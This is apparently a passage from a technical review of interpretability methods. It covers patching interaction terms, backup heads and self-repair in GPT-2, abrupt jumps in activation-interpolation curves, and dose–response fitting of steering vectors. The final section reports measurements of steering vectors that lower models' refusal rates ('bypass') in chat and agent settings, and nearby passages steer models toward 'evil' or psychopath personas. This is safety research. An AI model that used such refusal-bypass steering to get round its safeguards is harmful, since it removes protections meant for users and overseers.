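Information can reach a transformer's later layers without going through the patched component, because the residual stream and the other components in the same layer carry it past. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this route the bypass. Let Y(m, b) be the readout when the component has its value from prompt m and the bypass has its value from prompt b. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

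NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The interaction term (INT) is the difference between them:

INT = NIE − PIE

It is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is clean, and negative if it has a smaller one. (Terminology varies. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what is here the pure one.)

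Suppose the output is component × bypass, and both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. Denoising raises the component to 1 while the bypass stays at 0, so the output stays at 0 and the PIE is 0. Noising lowers the component to 0 while the bypass stays at 1, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the NIE is 1. The interaction is therefore 1. Raising only the bypass would also have no effect, so the interaction accounts for the entire difference in output between the two prompts.

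| Output | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| component + bypass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| component × bypass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the larger of the two | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the product as an AND gate and the maximum as an OR gate. If two components feed an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising one alone does nothing. With an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and breaking it requires noising both.

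Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures only the effect that flows through the component. But the bypass keeps its corrupted value, and the later layers respond to both, so denoising does not isolate the component as the word "pure" suggests. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old NIE becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed. Each score describes what the component does in one particular setting, not the component by itself.

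### What makes the interaction grow

The size of the interaction depends on how far the prompts move the component and the bypass, and on how curved the rest of the computation is:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the readout's second derivatives with respect to the residual stream, and H̄ is its average over all combinations of partial changes in the component and the bypass. In the product example, both changes are 1 and the relevant second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is 1. Green's theorem gives the same relationship for path credits, since noising and denoising move the component along opposite sides of the square.

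If the later computation is affine (a linear function plus a constant), its second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are. The interaction is also zero if the readout is nonlinear but the effects of the component and the bypass add, as in component² + bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how the interaction changes with distance for six attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention heads are components that copy information from one token position to another. They moved each head's activation in steps from its clean value to its value on the corrupted prompt and calculated the interaction at every step. The size of the interaction grew roughly linearly with distance for all six heads, although the interaction was negative for some and positive for others.

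At each strength, the interaction is the gap between two dose–response curves, one with the rest of the network clean and one with it corrupted. The gap grows linearly with strength if the average curvature is the same over the whole range. If it doesn't grow linearly, the component depends on the rest of the network more in some parts of the range than in others, perhaps because a later component has a threshold or saturates. For example, if the output is component² × bypass, moving the component halfway from 1 to 0 produces an interaction of 0.75, compared with 1 for the full move.

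The interaction can grow linearly even if the readout doesn't. If the readout were component² + component × bypass, for example, both curves would bend but the gap between them would grow linearly. The six lines are also averages over prompts, so they could look fairly straight even if the readout jumped suddenly at a different strength for each prompt.

Calculating the interaction at full strength takes only four runs, one for each combination of clean and corrupted. A sweep adds information when the interaction is uneven across strengths or appears only at intermediate ones. None of the six heads showed either pattern, so here the sweep mainly confirmed that the endpoint was representative.

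### When the two rankings disagree

To see whether the interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
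| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, with three random names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, with three random names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement is close when the two prompts are nearly the same, as when a single word changes from singular to plural, which makes both δ_M and δ_B small. Changing the corrupted prompt on the Mary and John task lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509 in the same model. These correlations give every head equal weight, including many that hardly affect the answer. A low value could therefore partly reflect the order of unimportant heads, although the important heads also change rank.

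Interactions are mostly absent from models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to check their methods because they know the right answer. In 99 of 129 compiled models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. A patching method could therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising differ in trained models.

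### The heads that each score misses

The Mary and John task is useful for finding such errors because researchers have studied it by removing groups of heads as well as single ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition Heads use this to steer attention away from John, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely.

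Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated both effects for each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three random names in the corrupted prompt. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the units are logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
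| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 under denoising and twelfth under noising. The effect of head 9.6, a Name Mover, even changes sign, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head makes the answer worse.

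Denoising has the opposite weakness. Head 5.5 ranks second under noising, but its PIE is close to zero. Its signal is about which name is repeated, which cannot help the model choose between Mary and John when the corrupted prompt contains neither. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repetition or support that detection. All nine are in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 is under denoising, at rank 19.

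### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any Name Movers, they removed the three they had found, all at once, by replacing their outputs with averages. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect "Backup Name Mover Heads".

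This is an example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a language model with 7 billion parameters. After they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

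*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream becomes larger.

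Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two in this circuit account for 39% of it after the Name Movers are removed. They suppress a name that the model is already about to predict, so they suppress "Mary" less when the Name Movers stop promoting it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports compensation when selected heads are kept but their weights are rounded to 4-bit numbers.

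Self-repair makes a full patch misleading for both the original component and its backup. Suppose the output is p + (1 − p)q, where p is the main component, q is the backup, and both equal 1 on the clean prompt. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough to produce it. Lowering q in steps also has no effect, since the output doesn't depend on q while p is 1. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

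Their solution is to remove the main heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters. With the three Name Movers removed, a documented backup head outranked another head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model gave 60%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

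### Do the backups switch on?

The usual description of backup heads suggests that they stay idle until the main heads fail, then take over. A single full removal of the main heads cannot test this, because backup heads that responded gradually would produce the same result.

Gong and colleagues reduced the Name Movers' output in four equal steps and measured the average harm to performance from also removing a backup head. This harm rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. Randomly chosen heads showed no such rise.

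Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. They moved Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 between their activations on two prompts with the names exchanged, and measured the contribution of ten heads in later layers. They then tested whether each contribution followed the form

E(λ) = c + γλ

where λ is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the swapped one. Seven of the ten heads fitted a straight line with a slope γ reliably different from zero. All seven slopes were negative, so these heads contributed more as the Name Movers' signal weakened. The steepest by far belonged to the negative head 10.7. If the same slope applies in the undamaged model, "repair" is just what these heads always do when their input changes.

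This is an advantage of the sweep, since a single removal cannot distinguish the explanations "switches on" and "responds in proportion". The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to three strengths and tested it at two in between, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the responses level off.

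On their scale, a "full" removal may also vary in strength. Replacing a head with its average activation puts λ near 0 on a typical prompt pair, but for head 9.6, λ falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. A researcher who averages the results is therefore combining interventions of different strengths.

### Finding the other component

An interaction term or a dose–response curve can show that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, but "the rest" is everything in the bypass. To find out which part matters, researchers have to intervene on two components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction between components A and B by

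effect of removing both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

If xINT is positive, each component matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup.

The backup heads show that it can be misleading to guess from a head's interaction term which components it interacts with. Removing the Name Movers barely changes the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, even though their negative interaction terms might suggest that they stand in for the Name Movers. Head 10.2 has a much smaller interaction term than 10.10, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same removal. Head 11.2 goes from harming the answer to helping it.

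Positive interaction terms are just as ambiguous. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative heads both have them, even though removing an S-Inhibition head makes the detecting heads less useful and the negative heads less harmful.

The same problem affects whole circuits. Removing all 26 heads in the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is missing, which no list of single-head scores would predict. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also found that removing head 10.0, 9.9 or 4.11 alone had almost no effect, although these heads contributed substantially in pairs.

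Ahmad and colleagues describe a case where a curve was a useful clue. As they weakened the two Name Movers, the contribution of negative head 11.10 fell and then rose instead of changing linearly. They suspected that 11.10 was responding through the other negative head, 10.7. When they moved 10.7 together with the Name Movers, the curve for 11.10 became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. The bend showed that their account was missing something, but they identified 10.7 from what they already knew of the circuit and a second intervention.

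GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, not counting groups of three or more. Gong and colleagues remove the main heads first and then need only 283 runs to score the remaining 141, but they have to know in advance which heads are the main ones.

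## Whether a sharp jump in the curve reveals a mechanism

The backup heads responded gradually where researchers had expected a switch. In other sweeps, the output hardly moves for much of the path and then changes almost all at once. Such a jump does not by itself show that the network has a mechanism with a threshold, like network B in the earlier example. Trained language models typically show a jump between any two unrelated prompts, and some readouts show one even when the network has no threshold.

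### Stable regions

The main evidence comes from a larger experiment, in which Janiak and colleagues repeated their blending test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They again blended in 50 steps at the last token, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The median curve stayed flat, jumped and went flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts "stable regions", where small changes in the activation barely affect the output. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jump. The curves became steeper during training and were steeper in larger models.

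The researchers suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, because similar prompts such as the "mist" and "dust" pair gave nearly straight curves. But a curve can also look straight because the two activations start close together, since any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2, on a scale where a straight curve has a slope of 1 everywhere, consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. Many of the low-slope pairs had nothing else in common, such as two unrelated passages that both ended in "and". So soon after the first layer, the activation at the last position probably reflects mostly the last token, so these pairs start close together. The "mist" and "dust" pair is better evidence for meaning because its last tokens differ, but it is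 one of only three similar pairs that the researchers chose by hand. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller.

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as a "notable exception". More recent work found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B, using rotations instead of straight lines, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or the method.

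The jump is also unlikely to come from a single unit switching. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output usually jumped only once.

### Real activations and random directions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already found flat regions in GPT-2 small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, they rotated natural activations towards random vectors while keeping their length fixed, and the output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a synthetic activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, the output began to change immediately.

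Heimersheim and Mendel suspected error correction. A network may represent more features than its activations have dimensions (superposition). Each active feature then causes slight false readings of others, and a network that filters out small readings would also ignore a small random push, because the push is spread thinly over many features. They also warned that the explanation might be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

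They also found that the output changed sooner when they pushed towards another natural activation than towards a random one. Random vectors that ignored the covariance of natural activations had much less effect, so a researcher who used them as the control could easily conclude that an ordinary direction was special.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned the error-correction idea into a sharper test. If the network filters out weak readings of each feature, a push along one feature should end the flat region sooner than an equally large push split between two. Let x₁ and x₂ be the push along each of two directions, as a share of the push that would end the flat region on its own. Their model puts the edge of the region at

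x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. With a larger p, a push split evenly between the two directions has to be larger, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) if the directions are equally sensitive.

The median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.02 for directions made from the average difference between random prompts. At p = 2.30, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger, compared with 41% if each feature had its own independent threshold. The effect is small, but p stayed above 2 for concept directions in six models and with three readouts.

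This evidence is about where the flat region ends in different directions. Flat regions also appear in random directions, so finding one along a steering vector doesn't show that the vector represents anything. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that a high p is not enough to show this either, because a preliminary search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also accept that flat regions might reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

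Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the jump depends on having natural activations at both ends. They moved an activation around a circle through two natural activations and measured how fast the activation several layers later changed. It changed slowly near each of them and quickly in between. Pairs of synthetic activations with matched statistics shared one slow region. The height of the peak in speed between the two activations separated natural from synthetic pairs with scores from 0.938 to 0.996 across models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the speed right at the starting activation also distinguished natural from synthetic ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues did not, perhaps because they used different models and a different readout.

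They then used the curves to choose steering strengths. For each token of English text, they varied the strength of a vector that steers Llama 3.1 towards Chinese and picked the strength past the jump at which the output changed most slowly. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength they had found on other data. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 69.1% and 68.1%. The position of the jump therefore contains useful information about individual tokens. However, the baseline used the same strength for all tokens, so some of the gain could come simply from varying the strength between tokens. A fairer comparison would be with a simpler rule that also adapts the strength to each token.

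Together these studies make it hard to dismiss the jump as an artefact, but they also show that it is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Suppose a researcher sweeps from a singular prompt to a plural one, sees a jump and concludes that the network has a mechanism for number. If two unrelated prompts would probably have produced a jump too, the jump barely favours that conclusion over other explanations.

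### How many layers can build one threshold

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large made the flat parts of the curve flatter and the jump steeper, so the jump did not appear at any one layer. The main factor was the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement.

Mild effects can build up over many layers into a sharp jump. Suppose x is a position between the two endpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every layer maps x to 3x² − 2x³. One layer moves 0.4 only to 0.35 and 0.6 to 0.65. After five layers, these positions become 0.03 and 0.97. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 for one layer and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, for ten. Although no layer contains a sharp threshold, an experimenter who saw only the final output would report one.

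Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the output of each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token position separately, at its average over the whole sweep, and the flat regions disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect. This shows that the MLPs are necessary for the flat regions, but it narrows down the mechanism only slightly, because every layer has an MLP and the MLPs contain much of the network's nonlinearity. MLPs alone are also not enough to produce the flat regions, since untrained models have them too and their curves are nearly straight.

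Normalization may also contribute to the jump, because its output depends on the direction of the residual stream but not on its length. On a straight line between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the midpoint is 71% as long as the ends, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. Interpolating along a straight line therefore makes the middle of the curve somewhat steeper. This can't be the main cause, since the jump was almost unchanged when the researchers used a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization and also kept the inserted activations from becoming unusually short.

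Flat responses could also occur because layers cancel changes of any kind. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. If they also counteract what an experimenter adds, small interventions would have little effect, whatever they represented.

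### Thresholds that come from the readout

Suppose an intervention moves the logit difference between two answers steadily from −4 to 4, so that it equals −4 + 8α. As in the Rome and Paris example, the probability rises much more suddenly.

| Strength α | Logit difference | Probability | Probability if the logit difference runs from −8 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
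| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

The last column looks almost like a switch. A more confident model will therefore seem to have a sharper threshold if the experimenter plots probabilities. Scoring only the top answer would exaggerate the effect further, turning both columns of probabilities into a step at 0.5. Plotting probabilities can't explain why larger models had steeper curves in the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, who measured distance in the residual stream, before the conversion to probabilities. They also plotted the logit difference for three dissimilar pairs, and it jumped in much the same way.

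Heimersheim and Mendel's main plots measure the change in output with KL divergence, which has a different bias. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If a probability moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005, and if it moves twice as far, to 0.6, the divergence is 0.020. The curve for any smooth response therefore starts flat. Comparing natural and synthetic starting points is still informative, because both curves have this bias.

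Scores based on generated text can also create flat stretches. Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimated how often steered models expressed a concept by sampling 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. If the chance of expressing the concept rose a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001 per response, there would still be about a two in three chance that none of the 384 responses expressed it, and the curve would look flat despite the increase.

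They also traced one feature of a curve mostly to the judge, the language model that labelled the responses. As they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the score rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had been counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. When they gave the judge examples of related words that should not count as evil, the early rise shrank substantially, even though the steered model was the same.

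### Averages can hide a jump, and medians can make one

The average response across prompts can look gradual even when each prompt's answer flips abruptly. For example, if five prompts flip at intervention strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of flipped answers measured at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on rises in equal steps from 0 to 1.

A mean curve can understate how sharply individual prompts change but can't exaggerate it, because its slope at any strength never exceeds the steepest individual slope there. If the mean jumps, at least some of the prompts must jump at the same place. A median, however, can suggest a shared threshold that doesn't exist. For the same five prompts, it stays at 0 until α = 0.5 and then jumps to 1. A median can also hide a large minority of prompts with straight curves.

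Janiak and colleagues recognised that their median curves could sharpen for several reasons, including the jumps in individual curves moving closer together during training. They therefore also found each curve's steepest slope and then took the median of those slopes. This median also increased with training and model size, so the typical pair did change more abruptly.

### When steering shifts the log-odds evenly

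Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory in which steering produces sudden changes in behaviour without any internal threshold. They assume that an activation is a sum of concept vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and that a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds of a concept, log[P/(1 − P)]. Adding α times the concept's vector then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount for each unit of α. Examples in the prompt add to the log-odds separately:

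log[P/(1 − P)] = aα + b + γNᵏ

N is the number of examples, and the researchers fit a, b, γ and k to the data. If N is fixed, the log-odds are linear in α and the probability follows an S-shaped curve, as in the table. The behaviour changes fastest where the log-odds cross zero, but nothing special happens inside the network at that point.

The team tested this by asking models whether they would say a given statement, with examples of answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. For each persona, they fitted the four numbers to 725 combinations of steering strength and number of examples. At strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results in Llama-3.1-8B, and the formula did as well in Llama-3.1-70B. It could also predict how many examples would tip the model towards the persona at a given strength.

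The assumptions limit what this shows. The theory covers only concepts that are either present or absent, and it treats the probability of the matching answer as the probability of the concept. The fit also uses averages over 100 prompts at each setting, and Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula describes these averages better than it describes the raw data. If the answer to each prompt flipped abruptly, at strengths that followed a bell-shaped distribution across prompts, the average would form nearly the same S-shaped curve. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to plot the log-odds for each prompt separately. The theory predicts a straight line, so a sudden step would count against it.

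The formula also fails at high strengths, where the average probability of a matching answer falls back towards 0.5.

### Why strong steering levels off

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar curve from a different model. In their simplified transformer, each prompt has a single vector, and one matrix converts it directly into logits. If p₀(z) is the probability of token z without steering, steering changes it to

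p(z) ∝ p₀(z) exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z after prompts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting prompts. The total probability P of the concept's tokens is then

P = ½ + ½ tanh(L(α)/2)

L is the log-odds of the concept. We could write any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in this S-shaped tanh form by choosing a suitable L, so the theorem's real content is how L behaves. L rises at a rate equal to the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all the others, weighted by their current probabilities. For the target concept, this difference is always positive and never exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest M. So L always rises, but not necessarily in a straight line, whereas Bigelow and colleagues predict a straight line.

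The proof needs strong assumptions. Every token must belong to exactly one concept, each prompt must contain only one concept, and the probability of a token must depend only on whether its concept matches the prompt's. The model must also have learned these probabilities perfectly and have no normalization and no layers after the intervention. In tests on 11 real models, most curves were S-shaped, with more exceptions for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying.

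For a real transformer, they prove a separate result about very high strengths. As α grows, αv dominates the residual stream, and the final normalization removes its length. The logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalization and W is the matrix that converts the stream into logits. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. Any nonzero vector v will produce this plateau if it is added at every position, including a random one (for some kinds of normalization, v must also have entries that are not all equal).

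This probably explains why Bigelow and colleagues' formula fails at high strengths. The matching answer is "yes" for half of their questions and "no" for the other half. If a model gives "yes" the same probability on every question and gives the remaining probability to "no", its answers will match half the time on average.

It also weakens the case for requiring a threshold and a plateau in graded-response tests. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the model's average error in predicting ordinary text also levels off as steering strength increases, as the limit implies, whereas the argument for requiring a plateau assumed that general damage would keep growing. A curve may therefore stop rising because one computation has saturated, or because the steering vector is so strong that the prompt has little effect on the output.

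### Controls for a jump

The control that takes the least extra work is to compute several readouts from the same runs. A jump that appears in the probability but not in the logit difference comes from converting logits to probabilities. If a jump in the probability also appears in the distance between downstream states, the network itself is responding abruptly. Researchers should plot these curves for individual prompts and report how steep each one is and where it jumps.

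Sweeping along random directions tests whether the jump is related to the proposed variable. These directions should have the same length and covariance as real differences between activations, because almost any direction looks special against a weaker baseline. For a patch between two prompts, a closer control is another pair of prompts that differ about as much but share the same value of the variable. If a sweep between two singular prompts jumps as sharply as one from singular to plural, the jump is not evidence about grammatical number.

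Testing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the curve comes from the architecture and the route the experimenter chose. Janiak and colleagues' results pass this test, and they hold across different readouts and in the slopes of individual pairs. The work on GPT-2 also tests random directions. Together, these results are good evidence that training makes networks respond abruptly between natural activations.

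To attribute a jump to a particular component, researchers also have to intervene on that component. They could freeze its output during the sweep, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did with all the MLPs, and check whether the curve straightens. Freezing other components of the same kind should leave the jump in place. If freezing each component alone straightens the curve only slightly, the layers produce the threshold together, and a search for a single responsible unit will fail.

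## What several steering strengths show that one does not

Response curves are weak evidence about which parts of a network produce an effect. They are more useful for showing how strongly someone has to steer a model and how much that achieves. Both can change between settings. Researchers usually tune a steering vector on single chat messages, but the same model may later run as an agent that uses tools and works through a task in several steps. If the vector has a larger effect there, a test at one strength can't show whether the same effect now takes less strength or whether steering can achieve more.

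### Potency, efficacy and the midpoint

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's efficacy, the largest effect it can produce at any dose, from its potency, which depends on the dose needed to produce a given effect. They usually measure potency by the EC50, the dose that produces half the drug's largest effect, so a more potent drug has a lower EC50.

To estimate these quantities for steering, researchers often fit a four-parameter logistic curve:

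response = r₀ + (r∞ − r₀) / (1 + (m/d)ʰ)

Here d is the strength, r₀ is the result without steering, r∞ is the level that the curve approaches at high strengths, m is the midpoint or EC50, and h sets the steepness. With r₀ = 0, r∞ = 1 and h = 2, this becomes

effect = d² / (d² + m²)

Suppose m is 10 in chat and 5 in an agent setting, and nothing else differs.

| Strength d | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio, agent to chat |
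|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

A researcher who tested only d = 2 would report that steering works 3.6 times as well in the agent. At d = 20, the same vector would seem to work almost equally well in both settings. The curves have fixed midpoints of 10 and 5, and the ratio shrinks because both curves approach the same plateau as d increases.

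A single ratio also fits more than one explanation. The ratio of 1.6 at d = 10 could come from a halved midpoint, or from an unchanged midpoint and a maximum effect 60% higher (on a scale that allows effects above 1). A second test at d = 20 would distinguish them, because the ratio would be 1.2 under the first explanation and still 1.6 under the second. In practice, the baseline and steepness can change too, so researchers need at least four strengths to fit the curve and more to check the fit.

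Some measures of potency also depend on efficacy. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) rates a vector by the smallest strength that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In the example, the chat curve reaches an effect of 0.1 at d = 3.3. If its largest effect were 0.2 instead of 1, with the same midpoint, the curve would reach 0.1 at d = 10. This may be the right measure for someone who needs a 10-point change, but it can't show why one vector needs more strength than another.

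### Refusal in chat and in agents

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole curves in both settings for vectors that make models refuse requests more often ("induce") or less often ("bypass"). The agent prompt contained the same request, word for word, along with dummy tools and instructions for using them. Pinto tested eight combinations of model and task across six models. Each combination used about 200 requests and at least five strengths covering at least a fourfold range.

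| Model and task | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Change | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% | 0.91 to 2.01 |
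| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% | not scored |
| OLMo-2-7B, induce | 16.7 | 37.1 | excluded | not scored |
| Starling-7B, bypass | 7.3 | 6.9 | excluded | not scored |

(The units of strength differ between models, so only the percentages and ratios are comparable.)

In all five scorable cells, the range of the ratio contains 1, so each vector would seem to work better in the agent than in chat at some strengths and worse at others. An earlier study by Pinto used the ratio at a single strength to classify models as amplifying or weakening steering in agents, and the new curves undermine that classification. In the worked example, where the curves differ only in midpoint, the ratio never falls below 1. The measured curves therefore probably also differ in steepness, baseline or largest effect.

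In the agent setting, the midpoint moved to a higher strength for Llama and to a lower one for OLMo, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. Opposite shifts can still give almost the same ratio, which was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B (induce) at 53. It is hard to infer the midpoint from a ratio measured near the plateau, as at d = 40 in the example.

The evidence for a rise comes from Llama alone, and it is fragile. When Pinto refitted the curve without the highest strengths, where random vectors could account for the difference between chat and agent, the 95% interval for Llama's shift ran from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. On the full data, moving the chat curve along the strength axis matched the agent curve better than rescaling its height in all five cells, but without the highest strengths it was clearly better in only three.

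One of the excluded cells shows how a fit can go wrong. When Pinto steered OLMo towards refusal in the agent setting, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then dropped to −0.005 at 43. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitting program treated the drop as the main trend and put the midpoint at 37.1, which is 20.4 higher than in chat. If the midpoint is instead taken as the strength where the response first crosses one half, it is 3.6 lower than in chat. Pinto accepts neither figure. Keeping the cell would have given the study its largest rise in midpoint and added support for its finding that midpoints move both ways.

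Several of Pinto's predictions failed. The earlier study had found no usable ratio for three model families, but the new sweeps gave one in every cell, so the earlier gap came from the choice of strengths. Pinto also expected that in three cells a single measured ratio would be compatible with no shift in midpoint, but this held in only two. The most serious failure was in a method for forecasting the shift before the model generates any text. The method had ranked the first four models perfectly, and then five, but it predicted that Gemma's midpoint would rise more than any other model's, when in fact it fell by 38%.

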